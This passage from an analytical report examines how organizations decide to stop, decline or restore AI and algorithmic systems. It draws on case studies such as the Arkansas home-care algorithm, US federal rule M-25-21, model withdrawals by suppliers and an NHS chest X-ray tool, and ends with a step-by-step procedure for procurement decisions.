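Half of the decisions involved doubts inside government about whether the system did its job. The practitioners whom Chappidi and Singh surveyed also mostly described ordinary failures. Legal action is less common than the table suggests, because nine of the 19 cases are city council bans on facial recognition or on predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. The other ten are lawsuits and formal complaints.

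Outside pressure was more common for the 31 systems cancelled when already in use. Critical press coverage played a part in 17 of these cancellations (55%), and 18 (58%) resulted from a government review or a legal challenge. At least four systems must have faced both, and as many as 13 may have faced neither.

Pressure to end a system could take years to work. Australia's online compliance system, widely known as robodebt, wrongly told thousands of welfare recipients that they had been overpaid. It ran for nearly four years, although reviews, press reports and legal challenges had shown the harm well before the end. Michigan's fraud detection software did much the same to people who claimed unemployment benefits. In both places, the agency assumed the software was right until a claimant proved it wrong, and critics had to prove the harm before the agency would switch it off.

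The German state of Baden-Württemberg came closer to clinical trial practice when it asked outside reviewers to assess PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was trying out. Their review informed the state's decision to drop the program.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns against algorithms rather than cancellations, so their sample includes algorithms that survived. They drew on three databases of AI incidents, earlier research and conversations with experts, and chose 40 cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct events. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use. An algorithm counts as abandoned if at least one owner dropped it, so the count includes PredPol, a predictive policing program that only some of the dozens of US police departments using it gave up.

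The researchers sort the events of a campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. Discovery: outsiders learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: they gather evidence. In Missouri, for example, home-care nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to them.
3. Dissemination: critics publicize what they have found.
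4. Dialogue: critics and the owner argue in court, in the press or on social media.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a regulator decides whether the algorithm will continue, change or end.
6. Death: the owner moves away from the algorithm, and people it harmed may seek redress. Most owners left its past decisions in place.

Some campaigns moved fast. The US National Eating Disorders Association had run a chatbot, Tessa, since February 2022. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they unionized and planned to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. An association executive accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa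 down.

Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017 without telling residents, who learned of it from a research paper 20 months later. Students filed public records requests and collected 3,600 signatures on a petition. By June 2020 the city said the pilot had ended, and its council banned predictive policing that September. After complaints, the Jordanian government changed an algorithm that allocates cash aid to poor families, but the algorithm was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

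Owners chose to end most of the 24 abandoned algorithms. Cases that went through a court or a regulator took much longer, often years. Lawyers who challenged Idaho's use of a formula to cut home-care budgets spent over $40,000 on experts and about 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether an algorithm ended, and how soon.

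| Factor | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumer products ended faster than systems that agencies used on people who might not know about them |
| Stated purpose | Critics could challenge a purpose such as cutting Medicaid spending more easily when the owner stated it openly |
| Dependence | Stand-alone chatbots were easier to drop than algorithms built into official decisions |
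| Public notice | Some owners that announced their plans early dropped them before launch |
| Outside access | Independent tests could lead an owner to stop, but outsiders often had no way to run them |
| Visible criticism | Press coverage and widely shared posts brought faster responses |
| Regulation | New bans on a type of system took less time than lawsuits under existing law |

These factors come from comparing 40 hand-picked case histories, which can't show how much each factor matters. Several also tend to occur together. Tessa, for example, was a standalone consumer product, and anyone could test it and post the results, so any of these factors could explain its quick end.

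### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas's algorithm was much harder to stop. The state pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people on low incomes with tasks such as bathing and eating, so that they can live at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed applicants and decided how many hours of help each needed. The state then merged two programmes into ARChoices and began to set the hours with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire. According to a chronology from the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

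Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of participants lost hours. One of them, a 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia, had her care cut from 46 to 35 hours a week. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article from IHPI, a University of Michigan health institute, officials defended the change by saying that the nurses' discretion had left room for favouritism and that many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had produced no data on how many people gained or lost.

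The woman sued, represented by Legal Aid, a non-profit law firm, and won after a three-day federal trial. During the trial, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had put her in the wrong group. But the ruling left the algorithm in place. The state had to restore her hours until it explained the cut in writing, and it promised to give other participants proper explanations.

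Fries still defended the algorithm and blamed the way the state had introduced it. He had recommended that people in the old programme keep their hours of care or have them changed gradually. If Arkansas had followed that advice, far fewer people would have lost care suddenly, and the state would have had less to undo.

In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court. Their complaint, summarized in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), accused the department of hiding the algorithm from public input when it made the rule. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs said their hours had fallen by 43% on average. Within two weeks the judge barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, but everyone else stayed under the algorithm. The state Supreme Court upheld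 the order that November. The Markup (2020) reported that during the litigation advocates also discovered that the vendor had made a mistake setting up the tool, and that several people had lost hours in error.

On 14 May 2018, more than two years after the change, the court ruled that the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the new method. It barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

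The algorithm outlasted this ruling, although Johnson and colleagues trace its end to it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the department adopted an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, arguing that it otherwise had no way to assess people. Legal Aid's lawyer argued that nurses could decide as they had before 2016. The judge suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt, a finding the state Supreme Court later overturned 5–2. The department then held five public hearings on a permanent rule, and on 8 October 2018 the judge allowed it to use the algorithm again. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 participants were overdue for their annual assessment.

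The department stopped using the algorithm in January 2019, when it switched to another method that a panel of legislators had approved the month before. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who led the campaign, credits press coverage with prompting legislators to demand a change. The court had objected only to how the state adopted the algorithm, which the state could correct with proper notice and hearings, so ending its use for good took a political decision.

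The replacement was simpler but still used algorithms. According to the lawyer's later account, also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system classified 30% of participants as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. A participant sued in May 2019, and two others joined the next year. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) describes the settlement. Johnson and colleagues connect it to the first algorithm, although the dates suggest it concerned the replacement. Under the settlement, a person who appeals in time now keeps their care during the appeal unless they opt out.

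### What public controversies cannot show

Redden and colleagues left out systems that continued, so their collection can't show how often bad publicity leads to withdrawal. Seventeen cancellations would mean that criticism usually leads to cancellation if the press had criticized 20 live systems, but if it had criticized 170, nine out of ten would have stayed in use. Johnson and colleagues included systems that stayed in use, but they chose cases partly by how much public information was available, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate either.

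The researchers also found many of their cases through publicity, so it may look more important than it is. Both searches would probably have missed a quiet cancellation like that of FMOL Health's billing tool. The reasons owners give publicly also don't always explain a decision. Relatively few owners in Johnson and colleagues' cases gave any reasons, and the researchers suspect that financial projections and shareholder pressure influenced some of the decisions.

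The two collections aren't independent, since both include PredPol and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Neither covers the office assistants and agents that organizations have bought since 2023, because Redden and colleagues finished their search in 2020 and Johnson and colleagues reviewed incidents up to the end of 2023.

### A rule that makes agencies justify continuing

The Arkansas recipients had to prove their case while the algorithm kept running. A US federal rule reverses that burden for some systems. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact AI met minimum safeguards. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply.

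AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as patient diagnosis. It does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards. Other agencies must do seven things for each high-impact use:

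1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete a written impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects after launch.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Ensure human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and use it in decisions.

The impact assessment nearly meets the first condition for a real choice, which is that the alternative be assessed. The agency must compare the expected benefit with its existing process, document the possible effects of both using and not using AI, and summarize the costs. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system checks the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

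An agency can still keep a system that does not meet every safeguard. Its chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. None of the seven safeguards apply to a system presumed to be high-impact if an official concludes in writing that it does not meet that definition. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and each such conclusion.

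The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system that breaks the rule would have to sue under another law.

### What agencies did

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline and checked their updated inventories.

| Agency | What it said or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four back to pre-deployment or retired them |
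| Labor | Said it had met the requirements and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
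| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Few of these changes are clear terminations. The four at Veterans Affairs are about 4% of the high-impact systems it had in use, and some may return after more work. The one system the State Department retired was a pilot. Labor and NASA did not say how many uses they had stopped, and Labor's statement would be true even if it had stopped none. The General Services Administration said it had not had to terminate anything, but its inventory does not sort uses by risk.

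The rule may have done more good through its safeguards than through terminations. Veterans Affairs now has records of testing and monitoring for tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Reclassifying a use can also be reasonable. The two uses the Energy Department moved out of the high-impact group were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one laboratory. A general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights.

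Other reclassifications are harder to assess. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security had already used the "determined not high-impact" label heavily in its January 2026 inventory. In an update published after the deadline, the department moved a few more uses into that group. One was a Customs and Border Protection tool that travellers use to verify their identity. According to FedScoop, the agency gave no justification for that change.

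In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that most uses of AI in recruitment, including tools that evaluate applicants, do not count as high-impact. The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI is not its principal basis (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026). The office said it wanted to help agencies that had been "overly cautious".

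Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being classed as high-impact. If an AI recommends 20 out of 500 applicants and an official carefully reviews only those 20, the official decides who gets the job, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 480. An agency that followed the guidance loosely could leave such a tool untested.

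Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, found other gaps that September. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes a review that found no testing documents for four of five AI uses at the US tax agency. The agency said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November, seven months after the deadline. The memorandum required the agency to stop those uses in the meantime unless waivers covered them.

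The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its AI inventory. Its inspector general then pointed to a pilot, missing from that inventory, that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact and managers disagreed. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so its count of zero was weak evidence that it had none. It accepted all the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create such a process.

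M-25-21 makes stopping the default, but officials in the agency using a system decide whether the default applies to it. They have a reason to decide that it doesn't, because the memorandum also tells agencies to speed up their use of AI. The rule would be stronger if someone outside the agency could check that decision before the deadline.

### When the supplier or a government withdraws the model

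A supplier can also end a buyer's use of an AI system, as happened in three of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues found. In 2020, for example, Clearview AI stopped offering its facial recognition service in Canada after privacy regulators began a joint investigation. Police forces there that used the service lost it whether or not they had doubts about it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they felt attached to its warmer manner. Within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

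OpenAI tried again in January 2026, announcing that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that was still many people for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Business customers could keep GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that organizations build inside ChatGPT. Software that used OpenAI's models directly did not have to change in February.

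An organization that used a custom GPT therefore had about nine weeks to test it on a newer model. A tool that drafts emails would have needed little work. For an assistant that summarizes case notes, someone would have had to check again what it left out, because the old test results applied to a different model. ChatGPT moved users to a newer model instead of shutting the tool down, so an organization that ignored the notice ended up with a system it had never evaluated.

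According to an October 2026 article in *Lawfare*, a US publication on national security law, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI had reversed its own decision when customers complained, but Anthropic could not simply restore its models for customers who needed them, because the government had forced the withdrawal.

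The effect on organizations that relied on those models would have depended on how easily they could do without them. A software team could probably have switched to an older Anthropic model or a rival's and worked more slowly for three weeks. A hospital or bank that had approved only one model for a sensitive task would have had to test a substitute in a hurry, use an untested one, or go back to doing the task by hand. Arkansas faced a similar problem in 2018, when thousands of people waited for assessments because the department said it had no other way to do them.

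A buyer that measured the alternative to an AI system before launch is better prepared to work without the system. For example, a council that has timed its social workers typing notes can work out how many extra hours it would need for three weeks without a transcription tool.

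## When is declining or withdrawing AI the wrong choice?

An organization can also make a mistake by refusing a useful AI system or switching one off. In 2025 an NHS hospital trust in southwest London withdrew software that picked out suspicious chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), the funding had run out, though the software hadn't failed and patients' results hadn't worsened.

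### A chest X-ray tool that lost its funding

In England, a patient whose chest X-ray suggests lung cancer should have a CT scan, which gives a more detailed image, within 72 hours. The trust used the AI to flag suspicious X-rays so that staff could arrange the scan quickly. Perkins (2026), in *Ethical AI in Radiology*, reports that after the trust introduced the tool, the share of patients scanned within 72 hours rose from 19.2% to 46.5%, and the share scanned on the same day rose from 4.0% to 22.1%. The average wait fell from 6 days to 3.6.

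Staff had mixed reactions to the withdrawal. Susan Shelmerdine, a London radiologist who studied the tool, told a conference that radiologists had come to depend on it and that some trainees could no longer report X-rays confidently without it. Radiographers, who take the images, were relieved because they had been explaining suspicious findings to patients and arranging urgent scans, and the trust had given them no extra resources for this work.

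*Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff two months after the withdrawal. The survey repeated questions from three earlier ones, and 40 of 187 people replied.

| Share of staff who agreed | Before launch | Early use | Late use | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benefits patients | 71% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| AI adds a logistical burden | Not reported | 52% | 26% | 35% |

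The 70% is weak evidence that patients lost something, because nearly the same share had expected a benefit before anyone used the tool. Only five of the 40 survey respondents reported on X-rays as part of their job, and they were the people most likely to miss the tool. Two of them were disappointed, and one had grown reliant on it.

It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the faster scans, because the trust reorganized its whole lung cancer pathway at the same time. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of a similar idea at five other NHS trusts, covering 93,326 X-rays. On randomly chosen days, the AI alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so they could report those first. On the other days it sent no alerts, though staff could still see its marks on the images.

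Prioritization did not clearly speed up patients' care. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff reported X-rays sooner, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but the hospitals rarely had the capacity to act on the reports quickly. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray.

The two results can both be right if the London trust's improvement came mainly from its new pathway. In an earlier, much smaller trial, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trust might therefore have kept most of its improvement without the software if it kept the pathway. Waiting times from after the withdrawal would help settle this, but neither Perkins nor AuntMinnieEurope gives them.

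Both groups in the randomized trial had AI, so the trial doesn't show that AI is useless for reading chest X-rays. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal and the human reader reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for people whose X-rays both had called abnormal. But acting on every AI mark would mean following up many false alarms. When experts reviewed the X-rays on which the AI and the human reader disagreed, they rejected 5,783 of the AI's possible nodules and confirmed 1,306.

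It is therefore unclear whether the trust's decision harmed patients, but money is a poor reason to end a clinical tool before anyone has checked what will happen without it. Packer and colleagues propose a protocol with three phases: an assessment before withdrawal, a gradual transition, and support for staff afterwards. At the conference, Shelmerdine also called on hospitals to plan for withdrawal before adopting a tool and to maintain staff's skills while using it. For the London trust, this could have meant comparing waiting times with the tool on and off, and giving trainees regular practice without it. The protocol is based on one trust's experience, and nobody seems to have tested it.

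### What doing nothing costs

Refusing AI can look like the safe choice because the organization carries on as before. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption by including a "do nothing" answer in a safety test for medical AI.

The researchers adapted 100 cases from written consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, so an answer could lose marks for recommending something dangerous or for leaving out something necessary. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to a cancer drug, and her next dose, due in two weeks, would presumably go ahead if nobody acted.

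In the 2026 version of the study, advice from 20 language models and four specialized medical AI tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions.

The "do nothing" answer was bound to score badly on these cases because a doctor had already found each one difficult enough to consult a specialist, and the researchers had looked for clinically important cases. On a test built from children with colds, doing nothing would score better than a model that recommended antibiotics. Wu and colleagues also caution that their percentages describe this set of cases and are not rates of harm in real clinics.

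In clinics that decline AI, doctors still examine patients, look up guidelines and perhaps refer patients to a specialist. If the specialist can answer within days, the 37% is a poor measure of what patients lose when a clinic declines AI. If the wait is months, ordinary care is closer to doing nothing, and refusing a good AI tool could do patients more harm.

In their second experiment, which is a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but they often left out good suggestions it made and still scored below many AI systems working alone. The experiment assessed written plans, so it can't show whether patients would have done better.

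*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an older trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, barely above the 74% scored by those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The newer experiment used a much stronger model. In both studies, physicians could have gained more than they did, so a clinic deciding whether to decline such a tool also has to judge how its doctors would use it.

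The evidence against holding back is stronger for some narrow tasks, because it comes from trials with patients. Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial of software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method.

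Neither trial measured deaths from cancer. A hospital could refuse the software until a trial does, but that could take many years, and if the software saves lives, some patients it could have saved will die during the wait. It would also be inconsistent for a hospital to demand mortality data only for AI if it buys new scanners because they show more detail.

### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

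Much of the case for stopping rests on medical practices that failed a trial, and AI differs from them in several ways. One is that an AI product may have changed within a year of failing a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older one, but it was no better at flagging cancers that appeared between screenings. The MASAI trial used the older version.

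Once an AI system has changed, results from the old version, good or bad, are a weaker basis for deciding whether to keep using it. The relevant evidence is a test of the current version, since a vendor's promise about the next one is only a forecast.

Buyers may have to arrange that test themselves. According to Perkins, the Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 manufacturers of medical AI in 2023 and 2024, and none met the requirements for monitoring products after sale. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, explain that US regulators let manufacturers specify planned changes in advance, and the evidence each change will need. This approach is less useful for unplanned changes in performance, for example when a hospital's patient population changes.

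Another difference is that a firm's result can depend on what its rivals do, whereas a doctor who stops prescribing a useless drug loses little if a colleague continues. Suppose a firm charges $110 to review a contract and spends $100 on the work, and an AI tool would cut that cost to $80. If no rival has the tool, the firm can decline it and still earn $10 per contract. If rivals adopt it and lower their price to $90, the firm either matches them and loses $10 per contract or loses the client.

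Competition makes it harder to stop using an AI tool. It also makes stopping less justified if the tool really does the work as well for less money. Rivals' adoption alone doesn't show that the tool does this, since some may have cut their prices by accepting errors that clients haven't noticed yet.

In other cases a bad system harms people who never chose it. Patients in the Canadian sedative trial could decide to stop taking their pills, but Arkansas residents whose home care was cut by an algorithm could not switch it off, and the officials who could were not losing any care. This makes stopping harder but more justified, because the organization's savings do not compensate the people it harms.

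An AI system can also benefit people who have no say in whether it is kept. If the London tool did speed up diagnosis, withdrawing it relieved radiographers but slowed diagnosis for patients who probably never knew about it. An organization that surveys only its staff before ending a system could miss the main loss.

The shortage of trials makes stopping an AI tool harder and less clearly justified. Someone who wants to end a medical practice can sometimes cite a large negative trial, but the evidence on most AI tools is too limited to show either benefit or failure. Even in mammography, one of the best-studied uses, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that only one randomized trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown that AI increases cancer detection. Ramsay (2026) notes that NHS England spent £21 million in 2023 on AI for chest images in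 66 trusts, although little was known about the tools' effectiveness and cost.

A lack of evidence is no better a reason to keep using an AI tool than to stop. An organization that can't tell whether a tool works could test it as the chest X-ray trial did, by turning it on and off on randomly chosen days. This method suits tasks that staff finish within a day and can still do by hand, such as sorting incoming emails. It would work badly for a system whose effects build up over months.

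Staff may also have lost the ability to do the work without the system. HMP Global Learning Network reports a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for other procedures. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop.

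*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
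| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. But three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill among beginners.

Office work can have the same problem. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* describes a company whose accountants had lost skills to an automated system. The loss became apparent only when the company discontinued the system, and it disrupted daily work, but the staff and the company found ways to recover. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm where neither workers nor managers had noticed the decline in skills.

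Staff posts may be harder to recover than lost skills. If a screening programme cut its staff to match the 44% fall in readings in the MASAI trial, it would have to do about 79% more readings to return to its old method, and it couldn't train the radiologists for that in a few months.

Losing skills and staff posts to AI makes stopping harder and can make an immediate stop less justified. Unlike a sunk cost, the work of rebuilding them has yet to be done, so it is relevant to the decision, but it mainly supports a slower exit. If the system is doing harm, staying longer may erode more skills and make the eventual exit more expensive.

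### Systems that come back

Withdrawal is often temporary, and many of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected it to be. Shelmerdine describes a cycle in which hospitals invest too much in AI, enjoy a honeymoon period, disinvest and eventually reinvest.

Bringing back a withdrawn AI system is legitimate if the reason for stopping no longer applies, or never did, and someone with the authority to refuse has decided to restart it. For example, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, went off sale in Germany and Britain in 1961. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that required pregnancy tests and contraception. The drug was still as dangerous to a fetus, but doctors were now using it for a different purpose and with controls aimed at the original harm.

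OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 was legitimate because the company accepted that withdrawing the model so suddenly had been a mistake. Arkansas's revival of its home-care algorithm is harder to defend. Public hearings satisfied the judge, but they could not by themselves resolve the recipients' other objection, that the algorithm took away care they needed.

When a firm switches off an AI feature, a software update or a change of subscription may turn it back on without anyone deciding to restore it or considering whether the original objection still holds.

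An organization can test a returning system before relying on it. In a silent trial, the AI processes real cases but staff don't see its output, so its mistakes cannot affect anyone. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at several hospitals. A silent trial shows how accurate the system is but not how staff will respond to it, so a short live trial would still have to follow.

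New funding would remove the London trust's original reason for stopping, but the trust shouldn't simply restore the old arrangement. Woznitza and colleagues now advise against using AI to reorder the X-ray queue in this setting. The trust could instead test whether the AI's marks help staff find cancers they would otherwise miss, and give radiographers paid time for the conversations and scans that follow.

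## How can an organization make a decision that can end in no?

An organization can be wrong to adopt an AI system and wrong to refuse one, so its procedure should keep both answers possible until someone has compared them. A buyer could do this in seven steps:

1. State the problem without naming AI.
2. Choose the alternatives to compare.
3. Fix the results that would mean yes and no.
4. Name the person who can stop the system.
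5. Run a pilot that ends unless someone renews it.
6. Negotiate how to leave before signing.
7. Review the decision on a set date.

Some evidence from medicine and public administration supports several of these steps, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. For a small purchase, all seven steps could fit on two pages.

### What the law and official guidance require

Three official texts support parts of this procedure. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary, so an employee can cite it but cannot enforce it.

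The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding. It places duties on deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, when those systems are "high-risk". This category covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary office tools are usually not high-risk.

Most of these duties have not begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A company that starts screening job applicants with an AI tool today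 could therefore use it for years without these duties, as could a company that buys the same unchanged tool after the deadline.

The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to leave their supplier. It has applied since 12 September 2025.

### State the problem without naming AI

A manager at a company that receives 120,000 customer calls a year might propose an AI call assistant, which listens to each call and drafts answers and notes for staff. If the proposal begins "we need an AI assistant for the call centre", the only open question is which one to buy. If it instead begins "staff spend too long on routine calls, and many callers only want to change their details", someone may ask why customers can't change their details online.

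NIST advises organizations to study a system's context early, so that they can make an "initial go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes that before a hospital tests AI that detects heart disease, it define which patients the software is for, what decision it informs, what it will be compared with and what staff will do with the result.

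The last item is easy to forget. In Ngwu's example, an AI checks heart tracings for signs that the heart pumps weakly, and patients it flags need an ultrasound scan. If a clinic has no spare capacity for scans, faster flagging only lengthens the queue, and the clinic's actual problem may be a shortage of scans.

### Choose the comparators

Suppose the call assistant saves two minutes on every call. That is 4,000 hours a year, worth $160,000 at $40 an hour. Correcting its errors costs $50,000 a year and the licence costs $90,000, which leaves $20,000 a year. Connecting it to the company's systems costs $60,000 once, so the company breaks even over three years.

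A better web form would let customers handle some of these requests themselves. It costs $40,000 to build and saves $100,000 a year.

| Option | One-off cost | Net saving each year | Result over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI call assistant | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Better web form | $40,000 | $100,000 | $260,000 |

The assistant looks harmless compared with current practice, and an enthusiastic manager might approve it for the experience, but it costs the company $260,000 compared with the form. To match the form, the assistant would have to save about $247,000 of staff time a year, or about 3.1 minutes a call instead of two.

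Even with no errors, the assistant would earn $150,000 over three years, well short of the form. With the errors, the supplier would have to cut the licence to about $3,300 a year for the assistant to compete. The form would be the better choice even if it saved only $14,000 a year. The company can therefore decide without precise estimates.

The company needs to check whether saving time would save money. The 4,000 hours the assistant would save equal roughly two full-time jobs, and they are worth $160,000 only if the company employs fewer people or gives its staff other useful work. The same is true of the form's savings. Some customers can't or won't use a web form, so the company would still need people to answer the phone.

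NIST recommends that organizations consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they manage AI risks. The AI Act is weaker on this point. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the law, deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before a public authority uses a high-risk system, or before anyone uses one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. The assessment must describe who could be harmed and how people will oversee the system, but it does not have to compare the system with an alternative. US federal agencies must make that comparison under M-25-21.

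### Decide which results would mean no

NIST asks organizations to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". A manager who has already seen the results can usually interpret them as a reason to proceed. Clinical trials guard against this with stopping rules, and a buyer can write a simpler rule before seeing the results.

The call centre's rule could be that the company buys the assistant only if it saves at least 3.1 minutes a call and its errors cost no more than $50,000 a year. If it saved 2.5 minutes, the company would not buy it, even though it had saved staff time. If the rule were that staff should "find it useful", almost any pilot would pass.

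The company should also work out how many calls to measure, because calls vary a lot in length and a few long ones can distort an average. Suppose their length typically varies by about five minutes either side of the average. The company could randomly assign each call to a member of staff with or without the assistant. About 450 calls in each group would be enough to tell a saving of 3.1 minutes from one of two minutes nine times out of ten. At 2,300 calls a week, collecting them would take a few days, but the company should run the pilot for longer because staff need time to learn the tool and customers may take weeks to report a wrong answer.

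Ngwu argues that a hospital should refuse to deploy a tool if its input data are unreliable, its accuracy does not hold up in the local setting, important risks to particular groups of patients remain unresolved, or no justifiable treatment follows from its result. These criteria are one clinician's proposal, and no hospital has tested them together. They are useful because a tool with an impressive overall score can still have any of these problems.

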